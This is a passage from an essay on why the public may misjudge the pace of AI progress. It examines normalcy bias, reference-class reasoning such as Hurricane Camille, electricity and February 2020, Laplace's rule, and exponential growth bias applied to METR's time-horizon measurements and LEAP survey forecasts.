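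### The claim that 80% of people have the bias

Popular accounts often state that 70% or 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. A common reference for the 80% figure is Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a magazine article rather than a study. Its listed sources include Omer and Alon's 1994 paper, but that paper is about how to manage disasters, not how many people have the bias.

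The 70% figure may come from a different finding. The journalist Amanda Ripley reported in *Time* in 2005 that at least 70% of World Trade Center survivors had spoken with others before leaving. This is milling, and someone who checks with a colleague may still take the danger seriously.

None of the evacuation, landslide or tsunami research above supports either figure. A single percentage would mean little anyway, because it would depend on when researchers asked. Nearly everyone may take a distant bang for a truck, but hardly anyone will still think so once the building is visibly on fire.

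### Inaction has other causes

The main criticism of normalcy bias is that researchers usually infer it afterwards, from the fact that people did not act. If two families in different towns hear a tsunami siren and go on eating dinner, and the wave reaches only one town, only the family there appears to have had a bias, though both did the same thing for the same reasons. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, also argues that the bias is weak when people face an alert, and that they largely construct it later, as they try to make sense of what happened.

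Missing information can cause the same delay. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station where people took up to nine minutes to evacuate when they heard only an alarm. With spoken announcements, directions from staff or a visual display, evacuation took between one and seven minutes. Passengers can't learn from an alarm bell what is wrong or where to go, so waiting for more information was fairly sensible. A supporter of normalcy bias could answer that the announcements worked by ruling out an everyday explanation for the alarm. The drill can't settle this, because clearer information should speed up evacuation whether the delay comes from normalcy bias or from missing information.

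Other people see the danger and stay anyway. Kinateder and colleagues list several possible reasons, including the cost of leaving, trust that the authorities will help and a lack of resources. In one hurricane study they review, knowing people's perceived risk improved predictions of who would evacuate by only 8% compared with chance. A simple count of people who did not evacuate before Hurricane Sandy would not separate those who lacked transport from those who thought the storm was nothing unusual.

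Diagnosing bias also affects who gets blamed. In *Navigating Theories of Actions on Disaster Prevention*, Daimon, Miyamae and Wang review Japanese research published mainly since 2010 and criticise its focus on individual psychology. They argue that this focus obscures social inequality, and that researchers tend to report the results they would like to find. Officials who blame every failure to evacuate on residents' psychology have less reason to ask whether the warning was clear or whether there were enough buses.

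Defenders of the concept can reasonably point to cognitive psychology. *How to recognize cognitive biases in risk perception in case of disasters* argues that many studies of reasoning and judgement have found biases that could lead to poor decisions in an emergency. If so, the idea does not depend only on survivors' later accounts. In *Analysis of Change of Disaster Prevention Awareness in Hidaka City, Hokkaido*, Miyamura and Tanaka (2016) found through questionnaires that having close people around reduced the bias, which suggests that it varies in ways researchers can study. Even Yamori accepts that the concept has helped to identify overly optimistic decisions.

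Defenders of normalcy bias need not claim that the tendency is always harmful. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* describes it as a stabilising function of the mind that normally keeps people from worrying too much about small things. But a habit that gives the right answer on most days is not obviously a bias. The evidence supports the modest claim that people tend to try a familiar explanation first, but it does not show how often they hold on to that explanation too long, or how many deaths result.

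### People rarely panic

Disaster researchers have found little of the paralysis that popular accounts sometimes associate with normalcy bias. In Quarantelli's summary, a very small minority of people are briefly unsure what to do in a sudden emergency. Most look for information and do what they can, and they become more active as the threat gets closer.

Wild flight is also rare. Quarantelli holds that it requires a confined space, an immediate risk to oneself, a belief that escape is still possible and a sense of being alone. These conditions are more likely in a theatre fire than in a flood. People usually evacuate with family or friends, and traffic accidents during evacuations fall far below their normal rate. Running from real danger may be the most rational response, so it is not panic in this sense. The excessive evacuation around Three Mile Island was not panic either, because it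 followed from confusing information.

Officials often expect panic anyway, and Quarantelli notes that some have withheld warnings for fear of causing it. Kim, Song and Nie (2026), in *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, report that assumptions about panic still influence emergency planning. In Omer and Alon's terms, the planners are showing abnormalcy bias. If this bias leads them to issue vague warnings, it can also prolong the delays blamed on normalcy bias, because a vague warning makes it easier to keep believing the everyday explanation.

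Almost all of this evidence concerns sudden physical disasters, so it doesn't rule out some rash reactions to news about AI, such as hurriedly selling shares or abandoning a degree. But it does suggest that anyone who softens an honest forecast to avoid public panic should have better evidence than intuition that the public might panic.

### What the bias would look like for AI

A normalcy bias about AI would lead people to revise their expectations too little after major news, and to describe new abilities as ordinary soon after AI acquires them. The insurance clerk might say that no machine could write a tactful letter refusing a claim, see a chatbot write one, and then decide that such letters had always been routine.

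A small revision is not enough to show bias, since the news may have been less important than it seemed, but a pattern of revisions would be more informative. People who expect to raise their forecast next month should raise it now, so if they are using all the available news, their past revisions should not predict the next one. If the public's forecasts rose slightly in every survey, that would suggest people were repeatedly underreacting. Prompt, large revisions after important news would count against the theory, and so would evidence that people still accepted the standard they had set earlier once AI met it.

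The evidence is mixed. The LEAP public's rating of AI's eventual impact rose only 0.07 points over nine months, which fits the theory, but a single revision can't establish a pattern. In a Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than people had expected. This fits less well, because someone who sees AI as business as usual should not find its pace surprising.

The theory fits both results if people notice the speed of AI change but assume that its consequences will be ordinary, like a resident who believes a storm is coming but not that their own street will flood. This is possible, but expecting modest consequences may also be sound judgement, as it has been so far for jobs and economic output. The public's forecasts of what AI will be able to do are better evidence of a mistake, because they have been too slow. But many things besides normalcy bias could explain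 why people expected too little.

Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, consider how known biases might distort views of AI. Their literature review proposes experiments but contains no new measurements of what people believe. They argue, for example, that people may underestimate unprecedented global risks because nobody can remember an event that made humanity extinct. They also argue that people who see many headlines about doom may come to think AI is more dangerous than it is.

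Both arguments are plausible, and together they show why a list of biases can't replace a survey. Roy-Stang and Davies note that researchers have identified more than 200 human biases, many of them overlapping. With so many to choose from, one can find a bias to explain almost any opinion about AI. Some of those opinions could even be products of the questionnaire. In their example of anchoring, a person is asked whether AGI will arrive before 2050, says no, and guesses 2081, but might have guessed 2200 if the question hadn't mentioned 2050. The numbers are invented, but a real effect of this kind would make answers about AI timelines depend on the dates in the question.

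### Other reasons for small revisions

Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation to normalcy bias. A person who never heard that AI had solved a hard mathematics problem can't have discounted the news. But inattention probably isn't the whole explanation, since LEAP's public sample is probably more attentive than most people, and in the Quinnipiac poll the better-informed generation was just as surprised by AI's speed.

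People may also hear the news and distrust its source. AI companies benefit when investors and customers believe their products are improving fast, so it is reasonable to discount what they say. Lindell and Perry's model separates this kind of judgement about the source from perceptions of the threat. Distrust could still mislead people when a company's claim is true.

Many people have also had little experience with the strongest models. Roy-Stang and Davies give the example of a policymaker who judges AI in general by the free version of ChatGPT. Someone who has only used a weaker chatbot that gets simple facts wrong has real evidence of that chatbot's limits, but not of the strongest models' limits.

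The Japanese tsunami survey also suggests that, after a spectacular AI advance, people may judge the next one against it and find it unimpressive. They would then seem to treat new abilities as ordinary because their standard for what is remarkable had risen.

Survey researchers could distinguish between these explanations with fairly simple experiments. The table gives a possible test for each.

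| Explanation | Possible test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalcy bias | Ask people which new ability would change their forecast, then ask again after AI has it | They accept that AI has the ability but now call it ordinary |
| Inattention | Tell a random half of the sample about a recent advance | Those who hear about it revise their forecasts substantially |
| Distrust of companies | Attribute the same result to a company or to an independent tester | The independent tester's report changes more minds |
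| Little contact with strong models | Give a random group access to a leading model for a month | Those with access revise more than those without |
| Anchoring on earlier advances | Remind a random half of a spectacular past advance before describing a new one | Those who get the reminder find the new one less impressive |

Normalcy bias is the hardest to test, because researchers must record people's standards before the advance happens. They must also determine whether people who later change their standards are making excuses or have good reason to reconsider. For example, someone who once said that winning at chess required general intelligence, and changed their mind after a computer won, had learned something true about chess.

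## Judging AI by past technologies and past scares

Nobody has yet seen machines that can do most office work, so people who hear that they are coming have to judge the claim by something they remember. The insurance clerk might think of the spreadsheet, which changed office jobs without ending them, or of a film about rebellious robots. Forecasters use the term "reference class" for the past cases that someone treats as similar. The choice of reference class can move a forecast by decades before anyone looks at evidence about AI itself.

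Most people probably don't deliberately choose a class of past events to compare AI with. They think of one case, assume AI will turn out much the same, and then adjust for the differences, often by too little. A clerk who remembers that the spreadsheet left the office intact may expect AI to do the same, with a bit more upheaval.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended a more careful way to use past cases, now known as the outside view. Someone planning a new kitchen normally thinks about the details, such as when the plumber can come. To take the outside view, they would find out how long a few dozen similar kitchens took, start from the middle of that range, and adjust only for a good reason. These would include kitchens that went badly, whereas people relying on memory tend to recall a single vivid case. The method is hard to apply to AI because there aren't a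 few dozen similar technologies to look up.

### People predict well when they know the class

People can be very good at this kind of judgement when the subject is familiar. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a single number, such as a film's total takings given that it had made $10 million so far. Other questions covered life spans, the length of films and poems, and how long members of the US House of Representatives serve. They then collected real data on each subject, including the takings of 5,302 films, and calculated the best possible guess.

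The best guess of a final total depends on how the totals of similar cases are distributed. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18 or 39. Most films earn little and a few earn a fortune, so the best guess for a film's total takings is about one and a half times what it has made so far, or $60 million for a film that has made $40 million. For total time in Congress, the best guess is the time already served plus a fixed number of years.

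The students' median predictions on all five subjects were indistinguishable from the best possible guesses. Without being told to, the students multiplied for films but not for people.

The students did worse on the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs. Reigns follow the same pattern as terms in Congress, so the best guess adds a constant to the years already served. The students did roughly that, but their constant was too large. When the researchers asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, while the real figures imply about 16. For a pharaoh who has already ruled for 11 years, the best guess is about 17 years in total, but someone who believes the 30-year figure should guess about 23.

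Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students started from the reigns of modern monarchs and shortened them, but not by enough. This explanation fits the errors well, but the experiment didn't test it. Someone might judge AI by the spreadsheet in the same way, starting from what happened with the spreadsheet and adjusting too little for the differences.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, ask whether the accuracy found in the experiment belongs to each person or only to the group. This is a serious concern, because a median can be accurate even when most of the answers behind it are poor. Marcus and Davis (2013) question the broader claim that the mind is a near-optimal calculator of probabilities. Responding to similar criticism, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) say that researchers use such models mainly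 to generate hypotheses and only rarely, as in the 2006 experiment, to argue that people are optimal at a task.

Even if the result holds for individuals, it gives little reason to trust intuitions about AI. The students at least knew what sort of thing a reign is, whereas people don't know which pattern to apply to AI. Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name. If the wait for AGI were distributed like human life spans, it would be nearly over, but if it were distributed like film takings, the best guess would be another 35 years.

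### Laplace's rule and the choice of starting date

In the 18th century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the standard formula for estimating the chance of an event when all you know is how long you have waited for it. The formula assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening each year, and that every chance from 0% to 100% seems equally plausible at the outset. Each year without the event makes the high chances less plausible. After *n* such years, the chance that the event happens next year is 1/(*n* + 2), the average of the possible chances weighted by how plausible each one now is. The chance that it happens within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

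The table applies the rule to AGI at the end of 2026, using three possible starting dates.

| Start of the count | Years without AGI | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Chance reaches 50% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12% | 2097 |
| Neural network wins a leading image-recognition contest, 2012 | 14 | 6% | 40% | 2041 |
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 17% | 67% | 2031 |

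Every row uses the same formula and the same evidence, which is that AGI has not arrived. Only the starting date differs, and it changes the chance of AGI arriving next year by a factor of 12.

There are reasons to choose each date. A count from 1956, when researchers began trying to build intelligent machines, includes all their failures. But computers in the 1960s were so weak that failure was almost certain, and those years may be poor evidence about 2027. A count from 2022 includes only years with AI systems somewhat like today's. But starting there assumes that ChatGPT began a new era, and a short count gives a high chance for almost anything. For example, if an inventor started work on a perpetual motion machine four years ago, the rule gives a 17% chance of success next year.

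The rule also leaves out progress, so a year in which AI improves enormously counts the same as a year in which nothing happens, as long as neither brings AGI. If 2027 passes without AGI, the 50% date in the top row moves from 2097 to 2099, however much AI improves that year.

Experts' forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by researchers, compares two large expert surveys held a year apart. The median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The experts were at least responding to what AI could do, though these shifts don't prove that the new dates are right.

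The students in Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study didn't reason according to Laplace's rule. A similar all-purpose rule, under which the best guess for any total is double the amount so far, fitted their answers badly. People who know something about life spans use that knowledge when they estimate one. Someone who applies Laplace's rule to AI chooses to ignore everything they know about the subject, which makes sense as a starting point but not as a final answer.

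### Hurricane Camille and Hurricane Katrina

People make the most damaging mistakes with reference classes when they judge the whole class by one memorable case. Hurricane Camille struck the Mississippi coast on 17 August 1969 with winds of 190 miles per hour, according to Claims Journal's *Gulf Coast Can't Forget Hurricane Camille of 40 Years Ago* (2009). For the next 36 years, people there believed Camille was as bad as a hurricane could get.

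Hurricane Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005 as a Category 3 storm, with weaker winds than Camille, which had been a Category 5. But Katrina was much larger, and it had begun pushing water toward the coast while it was still a Category 5 at sea. The Sun Herald's *Camille vs. Katrina* (2019) gives Katrina a storm surge of 27.8 feet, compared with 24.6 feet for Camille, and winds that reached twice as far east of the centre. Katrina killed 238 people in Mississippi, where Camille had killed 143. A longtime county supervisor told the newspaper, "The bad thing was we gauged everything by Camille."

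Reporters heard the same reasoning from survivors soon after the storm. Brian Moliere, who spoke to the Jackson Free Press, had swum to safety during Camille and planned to wait out Katrina in the attic of a house about a block from the sea. The surge blew out the walls and carried Moliere 800 feet. Isaac Darensbourg, a musician in Bay St. Louis, had also stayed for Camille and "figured it'd be the same". As the water rose, the family had to chisel through a ceiling to reach the attic.

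These people had learned a good deal from surviving Camille about what a similar storm would do to them, but they mistakenly treated the worst storm they remembered as the worst one possible. Some of their neighbours had made the same mistake a generation earlier. *Hurricane Camille* (Lindsey, 2022) notes that many residents in 1969 had lived through Hurricane Betsy in 1965, and some through a severe storm in 1947, which led some of them to believe they could safely stay at home.

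It is much less clear how many people died for this reason. The journalist David A. Graham quotes a Red Cross official who had heard from someone in Mississippi emergency management that Camille's memory killed more people than anything else in Katrina. That is a second-hand opinion, and the official's description of Camille as "a mostly-wind event" is doubtful, since its surge was more than 24 feet. A better explanation may be that Katrina's surge reached places that had stayed dry in 1969. One woman told the Sun Herald that Camille's water had only covered the docks at the place where she later lived, but Katrina's stood seven and a half feet deep in the house.

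Evacuation figures don't settle the question either. The National Weather Service's *Service Assessment* (2006) puts the evacuation rate near 80%, but its detailed figures cover New Orleans and a neighbouring parish, not the Mississippi coast. To measure Camille's effect, researchers would have to compare people who had lived through it with newcomers on the same streets. Experience doesn't always make people stay. Bobby Carter, who at 15 was out on a surfboard as Camille approached, took the family to Florida before Katrina.

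The day before landfall, the weather service's New Orleans office also compared Katrina to Camille. Its bulletin described the storm as "rivaling the intensity of Hurricane Camille of 1969" and predicted that most of the area would be uninhabitable for weeks. The weather service believes the blunt wording helped officials to get people out, and it probably did. But people whose houses had survived Camille may have thought they could survive a storm of similar intensity. Comparing AI to a past event carries the same risk, because listeners will remember how that event turned out for them.

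### How a near miss changes the next decision

Experiments give better evidence than survivors' stories that a lucky escape can make people less careful. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) defines a near miss as an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't because of luck. In one experiment, people told about a past near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In another, about whether to evacuate from a hurricane, the researchers varied the stated probability of damage and still found a strong effect. According to a press release on Newswise, specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same error as the general public.

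The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, after a tree falls just beside a house, one owner may conclude that the house is safe in a storm, while another may conclude that the remaining trees need cutting back. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a household, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

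The reason for this is less certain. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, suggests that a harmless near miss changes how bad people expect the next event to be, rather than how likely they think it is. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that it also made people more optimistic in general but did not change their willingness to take risks. These explanations are compatible, and if they are right, repeating the probability of a hurricane won't help much, because people who have been lucky may already accept the probability and still expect no harm.

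Most of this research uses imaginary storms, and real events can have more complicated effects. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that after a wildfire narrowly missed their community, residents thought the risk was lower than before but were more willing to take nine different precautions. They may have felt the worst was over and still remembered how unprepared they had been. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency, developed using answers from 298 people.

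None of these experiments involved AI, but the insurance clerk could interpret a past scare in the same two ways. Suppose the clerk's firm bought claims software ten years ago, amid talk of redundancies, and nobody lost a job. The clerk could conclude that claims handlers are safe from computers, or remember that the software failed only because it couldn't read doctors' letters, which a chatbot now reads easily. Both interpretations fit what happened, but only the second would make the clerk pay attention to the chatbot. People can interpret the AI security incidents of 2026 in either way.

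### Electricity and the internet

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that even a very powerful technology affects the economy only as fast as people and organizations can put it to use. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity and the internet both had enormous effects.

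Factories began to install electric motors in the late 19th century, but many owners just replaced the steam engine and left everything else as it was. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. An insurance firm faces a similar problem with AI. A chatbot may write a good letter refusing a claim today, but the firm still has to connect it to old computer systems, satisfy a regulator and decide who is responsible when a letter is wrong.

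AI test scores have risen fast with little effect yet on employment or economic output, as one would also expect if abilities improve quickly and organizations change slowly.

But AI needs much less new equipment in the workplace than electricity did. Insurance offices, for example, already have computers and internet connections. Unlike an electric motor, AI may also do some of the reorganizing, such as rewriting old computer systems. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, which suggests that adoption may be quicker this time. The comparison is also mainly about how technologies spread, so it is little help in predicting how soon AI will reach a given level of ability.

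People can also draw the wrong conclusion from the word "normal". On LEAP's impact scale, the public's average rating for AI was closer to credit cards than to electricity. So someone who believes AI is the next electricity should expect a bigger change than the average public respondent does, even if that change takes a long time.

### Earlier disappointments and science fiction

A sceptic may prefer to judge AI by its own past. The organizers of the Dartmouth workshop hoped for significant progress in a single summer. Enthusiasm and funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised more than they could deliver. Under a demanding definition of AGI such as LEAP's, everyone who has said it was close has been wrong so far. Unlike the other comparisons, this long record is about AI itself.

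Bold predictions of human-level AI have expected it too soon, but recent forecasts of how AI would do on specific tests have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. Someone who knows only about the old disappointments is like the people who had survived Hurricane Camille. Such a person is drawing on real experience but may not be adjusting enough for how today's systems differ from the ones they remember. Sceptics can fairly reply that people also said the systems of the 1980s were different from earlier ones.

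Many people know intelligent machines mainly from films and novels. Fiction has some value because no historical event involved a machine that could plan, deceive people or pursue its own aims. A story can make such a machine concrete enough to think about, much as an invented hurricane helps emergency planners find gaps in an evacuation plan.

Fiction is nearly worthless, though, as evidence about what will happen. Writers choose events that make a good plot, which needs a villain and usually a hero who can win. They have little reason to show ten years of slow change in the insurance industry. How often robots rebel in films is therefore no guide to how often they would do so in life. Resemblance to a film is also no reason to dismiss a warning, because depicting an event doesn't make it less likely.

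### February 2020

In his 2026 essay *Something Big Is Happening*, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer compares the present to February 2020, when most people in Europe and America were still going to work as usual, weeks before covid-19 shut their offices.

The comparison corrects the mistake of seeing nothing unusual and concluding that nothing is coming. In February 2020, an ordinary street was very poor evidence about the following month. People who followed the case numbers had better evidence, even though they sounded alarmist. Similarly, the clerk's office may look much the same as it did in 2022, but that is weak evidence about 2030. The comparison also shows that a steadily doubling quantity can seem small until shortly before it is overwhelming.

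However, Shumer picked a case whose ending everyone knows. Someone taking the outside view would ask what usually happens when well-informed people warn about a dangerous new outbreak, and would have to include SARS in 2003, bird flu in 2005, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. None of these led to months of lockdown in Europe or America. By this rough count, which includes Covid, one warning in five came true on the scale that Shumer has in mind. A 20% chance of a pandemic is still a good reason to stock the cupboard, just as a 5% chance of fire is a good reason to walk downstairs, but it is much lower than the near certainty that the memory of 2020 suggests.

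AI also differs from a virus in ways that matter for speed. A virus spreads whether or not anyone wants it, while an insurance firm has to decide to buy AI and then make it work. The pandemic had a natural timescale of weeks, but the clerk has no comparable guide to whether to think in months or decades. In 2020 people could also protect themselves by staying at home. Shumer works in the AI industry, which gives readers some reason to discount the warning, although insiders may also see changes before others do.

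The comparisons to electricity and to February 2020 are useful for different questions. The history of electricity can help estimate how long firms will take to adopt AI once it works. February 2020 shows why a lack of change so far doesn't mean that none is coming. A person could learn from both, and expect AI's abilities to surprise people soon while most offices take years to reorganize. People go wrong when they take a date from a comparison that supports only a general lesson.

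### Which comparisons the public uses

In the questions discussed so far, neither LEAP nor Quinnipiac asked people what they compare AI with. LEAP's impact scale comes closest, but the researchers supply the comparisons, so a person who rates AI's impact near that of credit cards may never have connected the two before.

Researchers could learn more by asking people which past event AI reminds them of before asking for dates. They could also tell a random half of a sample that AI is the next electricity, tell the other half that the present resembles February 2020, and compare their forecasts. A large gap would suggest that many people's AI timelines depend on whichever comparison they heard most recently.

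It may also be possible to infer from people's forecasts what pattern they have in mind. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this with students' predictions of time spent on hold to a telephone box office, for which they had no reliable data on real waits. The pattern they inferred implies that someone who has waited three minutes should expect to wait about four in total.

The LEAP public's answers about software tasks are hard to reconcile, and memories of earlier AI booms may be part of the reason. The public forecast that AI's time horizon would grow by 1.5 hours over the remaining eight months of 2026. Even at that rate, it would reach eight hours in 2029, but the public's forecast was 2037, which implies a sharp slowdown. Someone who remembered earlier booms would expect a slowdown, though some respondents may have chosen 2037 just because it felt comfortably far away.

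## Misjudging steady doubling

The public's forecast of 2037 for eight-hour software tasks may also reflect exponential growth bias. Many people who see a quantity doubling repeatedly expect it to keep growing in roughly a straight line. Psychologists have measured this bias since the 1970s, and it is strong enough to make a wait of a year or two look like a decade. But it doesn't easily explain why the same public expected AI's time horizon to double during the rest of 2026, and there are reasonable arguments that growth will slow.

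### How far people fall short

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period. If it starts at *a* and grows at rate *b*, its value after *x* periods is *y* = *a* × e^(*bx*). For something that doubles each period, *b* is about 0.69.

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the result in a formula. When the true growth factor was e^*b*, people answered as if it were α × e^(β*b*), with α at 1 or slightly above and β typically below 0.2. A β of 1 would mean no bias, and a β of 0 would mean seeing almost no growth.

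Each number in the series 1, 2, 4, 8 is double the last, but a person with a β of 0.2 and an α of 1 expects each new number to be only about 15% larger. After five more steps, the number has grown 32-fold, while this person expects it only to have doubled.

Showing people more of the series doesn't eliminate the error. Inverting the series helps more. For example, the number of residents per case of a disease halves whenever the number of cases doubles. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 experiment, people made much smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers rather than graphs answered correctly.

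Later researchers found the same error in household finance. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define the bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". In an experiment reported in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated what they would have at retirement. At 7% annual interest, for instance, $1,000 grows to about $15,000 in 40 years, but someone who assumes it earns the same $70 every year would expect $3,800.

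### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

The covid-19 pandemic let psychologists study the bias while a real quantity was doubling. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies from the second half of March 2020. The participants were Americans who did paid tasks on Amazon's MTurk website.

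In one study, people estimated the total number of US cases for each day from 17 to 21 March. Their average answers formed almost a straight line, and they underestimated the growth over those days by 45.7%. Their figures were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they weren't simply underestimating the number of cases. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did.

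The researchers then tried to correct this error by telling a randomly chosen group that many people wrongly imagine cases rising by a constant amount, and that US cases were doubling every three days. This group gave more accurate estimates than a group that was not told this, and also supported social distancing more.

In the last study, everyone learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. Some people gave their answer at once, while others first estimated the total at four earlier points, three days apart. Those who estimated in steps gave final estimates 173% higher and, again, supported distancing more. This result is more convincing because both groups had the same facts. Telling people about a common mistake might also hint at how worried the researchers want them to be, and asking for intermediate estimates does this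 much less.

The evidence that the correction changed people's opinions is weaker than the evidence that it changed their estimates. If neither method had affected support for distancing, differences as large as those observed would have appeared about 2% of the time. For the estimates in the last study, the equivalent probability was below 0.01%.

At least one later experiment replicated the main result. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, a 2021 German study, taught political science students about exponential growth, which reduced their bias and raised their approval of the restrictions. A separate survey of students in Germany, *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, found that 39% strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example. However, students are used to being taught, so teaching may work less well on the general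 public, and people who approve of distancing may not practice it.

These successes are somewhat surprising, because in earlier research the bias had persisted despite instruction, even when researchers paid for correct answers, and among people with more mathematical training. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made people readier to learn, since it threatened them personally and filled the news. If so, the same lesson might not work as well on an insurance clerk who doesn't expect AI to affect them.

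### From 1.5 hours to eight hours

For AI, the closest thing to a case count is the time horizon. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to each AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. The time horizon measured 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened in April 2026, so it had to grow by a factor of 5.3, or 2.4 doublings, to reach eight hours.

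How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR originally estimated about seven months, based on models released since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, puts the doubling time at three to four months for more recent models. The table uses doubling times of four and seven months. It also starts the count from the estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR added on 8 May, which leaves 1.4 doublings.

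| Horizon doubles every | Eight hours, counting from 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Eight hours, counting from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | February 2027 | October 2026 |
| 7 months | September 2027 | February 2027 |

The public's median of 2037 implies a doubling time of about four and a half years if the count starts in April, and about eight years if it starts in May.

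The earliest date in the table has already passed, but METR's series ends with its 8 May estimate. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) cites an outside reconstruction, based on a different index of AI ability, that puts the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September. If that is roughly right, the 80% horizon passed eight hours within five months of the survey.

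The measurements are uncertain, but not by enough to make 2037 plausible. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or between five and eight months of growth.

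The growth has also been less steady than a doubling time suggests. *tdko's Shortform* (forum user tdo, 2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. Anyone following this figure would have seen it hardly move for three months in late 2025, then more than triple by the following April.

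### Whether the bias can produce 2037

The bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria measured is large enough to produce an answer of 2037. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a person with a β of 0.13 would see it doubling every four and a half years and give that answer. If it doubles every four months, a β of 0.07 gives the same answer. Both values fit the typical result of "below 0.2".

But with a true doubling time of seven months, the public's forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 corresponds to a β of 0.83, which is hardly any bias. The formula gives each person a single β, so it can't produce both answers.

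A cruder version of the bias is to draw a straight line through past data and extend it. The result depends heavily on where the line starts. The table shows when lines drawn from METR's estimates for three of OpenAI's models to the two 2026 figures reach eight hours.

| Line starts at | Passing through 1.5 hours in April 2026 | Passing through 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 (almost zero) | 2057 | 2037 |
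| GPT-4, March 2023 (37 seconds) | 2039 | 2031 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (25 minutes) | 2030 | 2027 |

The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-5 come from METR's older set of tasks. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new results generally fell within the old margins of error, so mixing figures from the two sets shouldn't matter much here.

A straight line based on the average pace over the whole history of language models can therefore give 2037 or a much later date, while one based only on the past year gives a date between 2027 and 2030. So exponential growth bias could explain an answer of 2037 among people who think AI has improved slowly since 2019, but not among people who expected three hours by December, because even a straight line through that forecast gives 2029.

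A forecast that turns out too low isn't necessarily evidence of the bias, because growth can speed up even when the forecaster has extended the trend correctly. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, knew the doubling trend and used it. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at 50% success would be 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the trend implied. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

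None of the experiments on savings or coronavirus cases tested beliefs about AI, so applying their results to AI timelines is an inference. The study in which people made intermediate estimates would be easy to adapt to AI. Researchers could tell all participants how long the time horizon has been taking to double, then ask them what year it will reach eight hours. A random half would first forecast it one doubling at a time. If that half gave much earlier years than the other half, the bias would be a good explanation for the public's late dates.

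### Reasons to expect a slowdown

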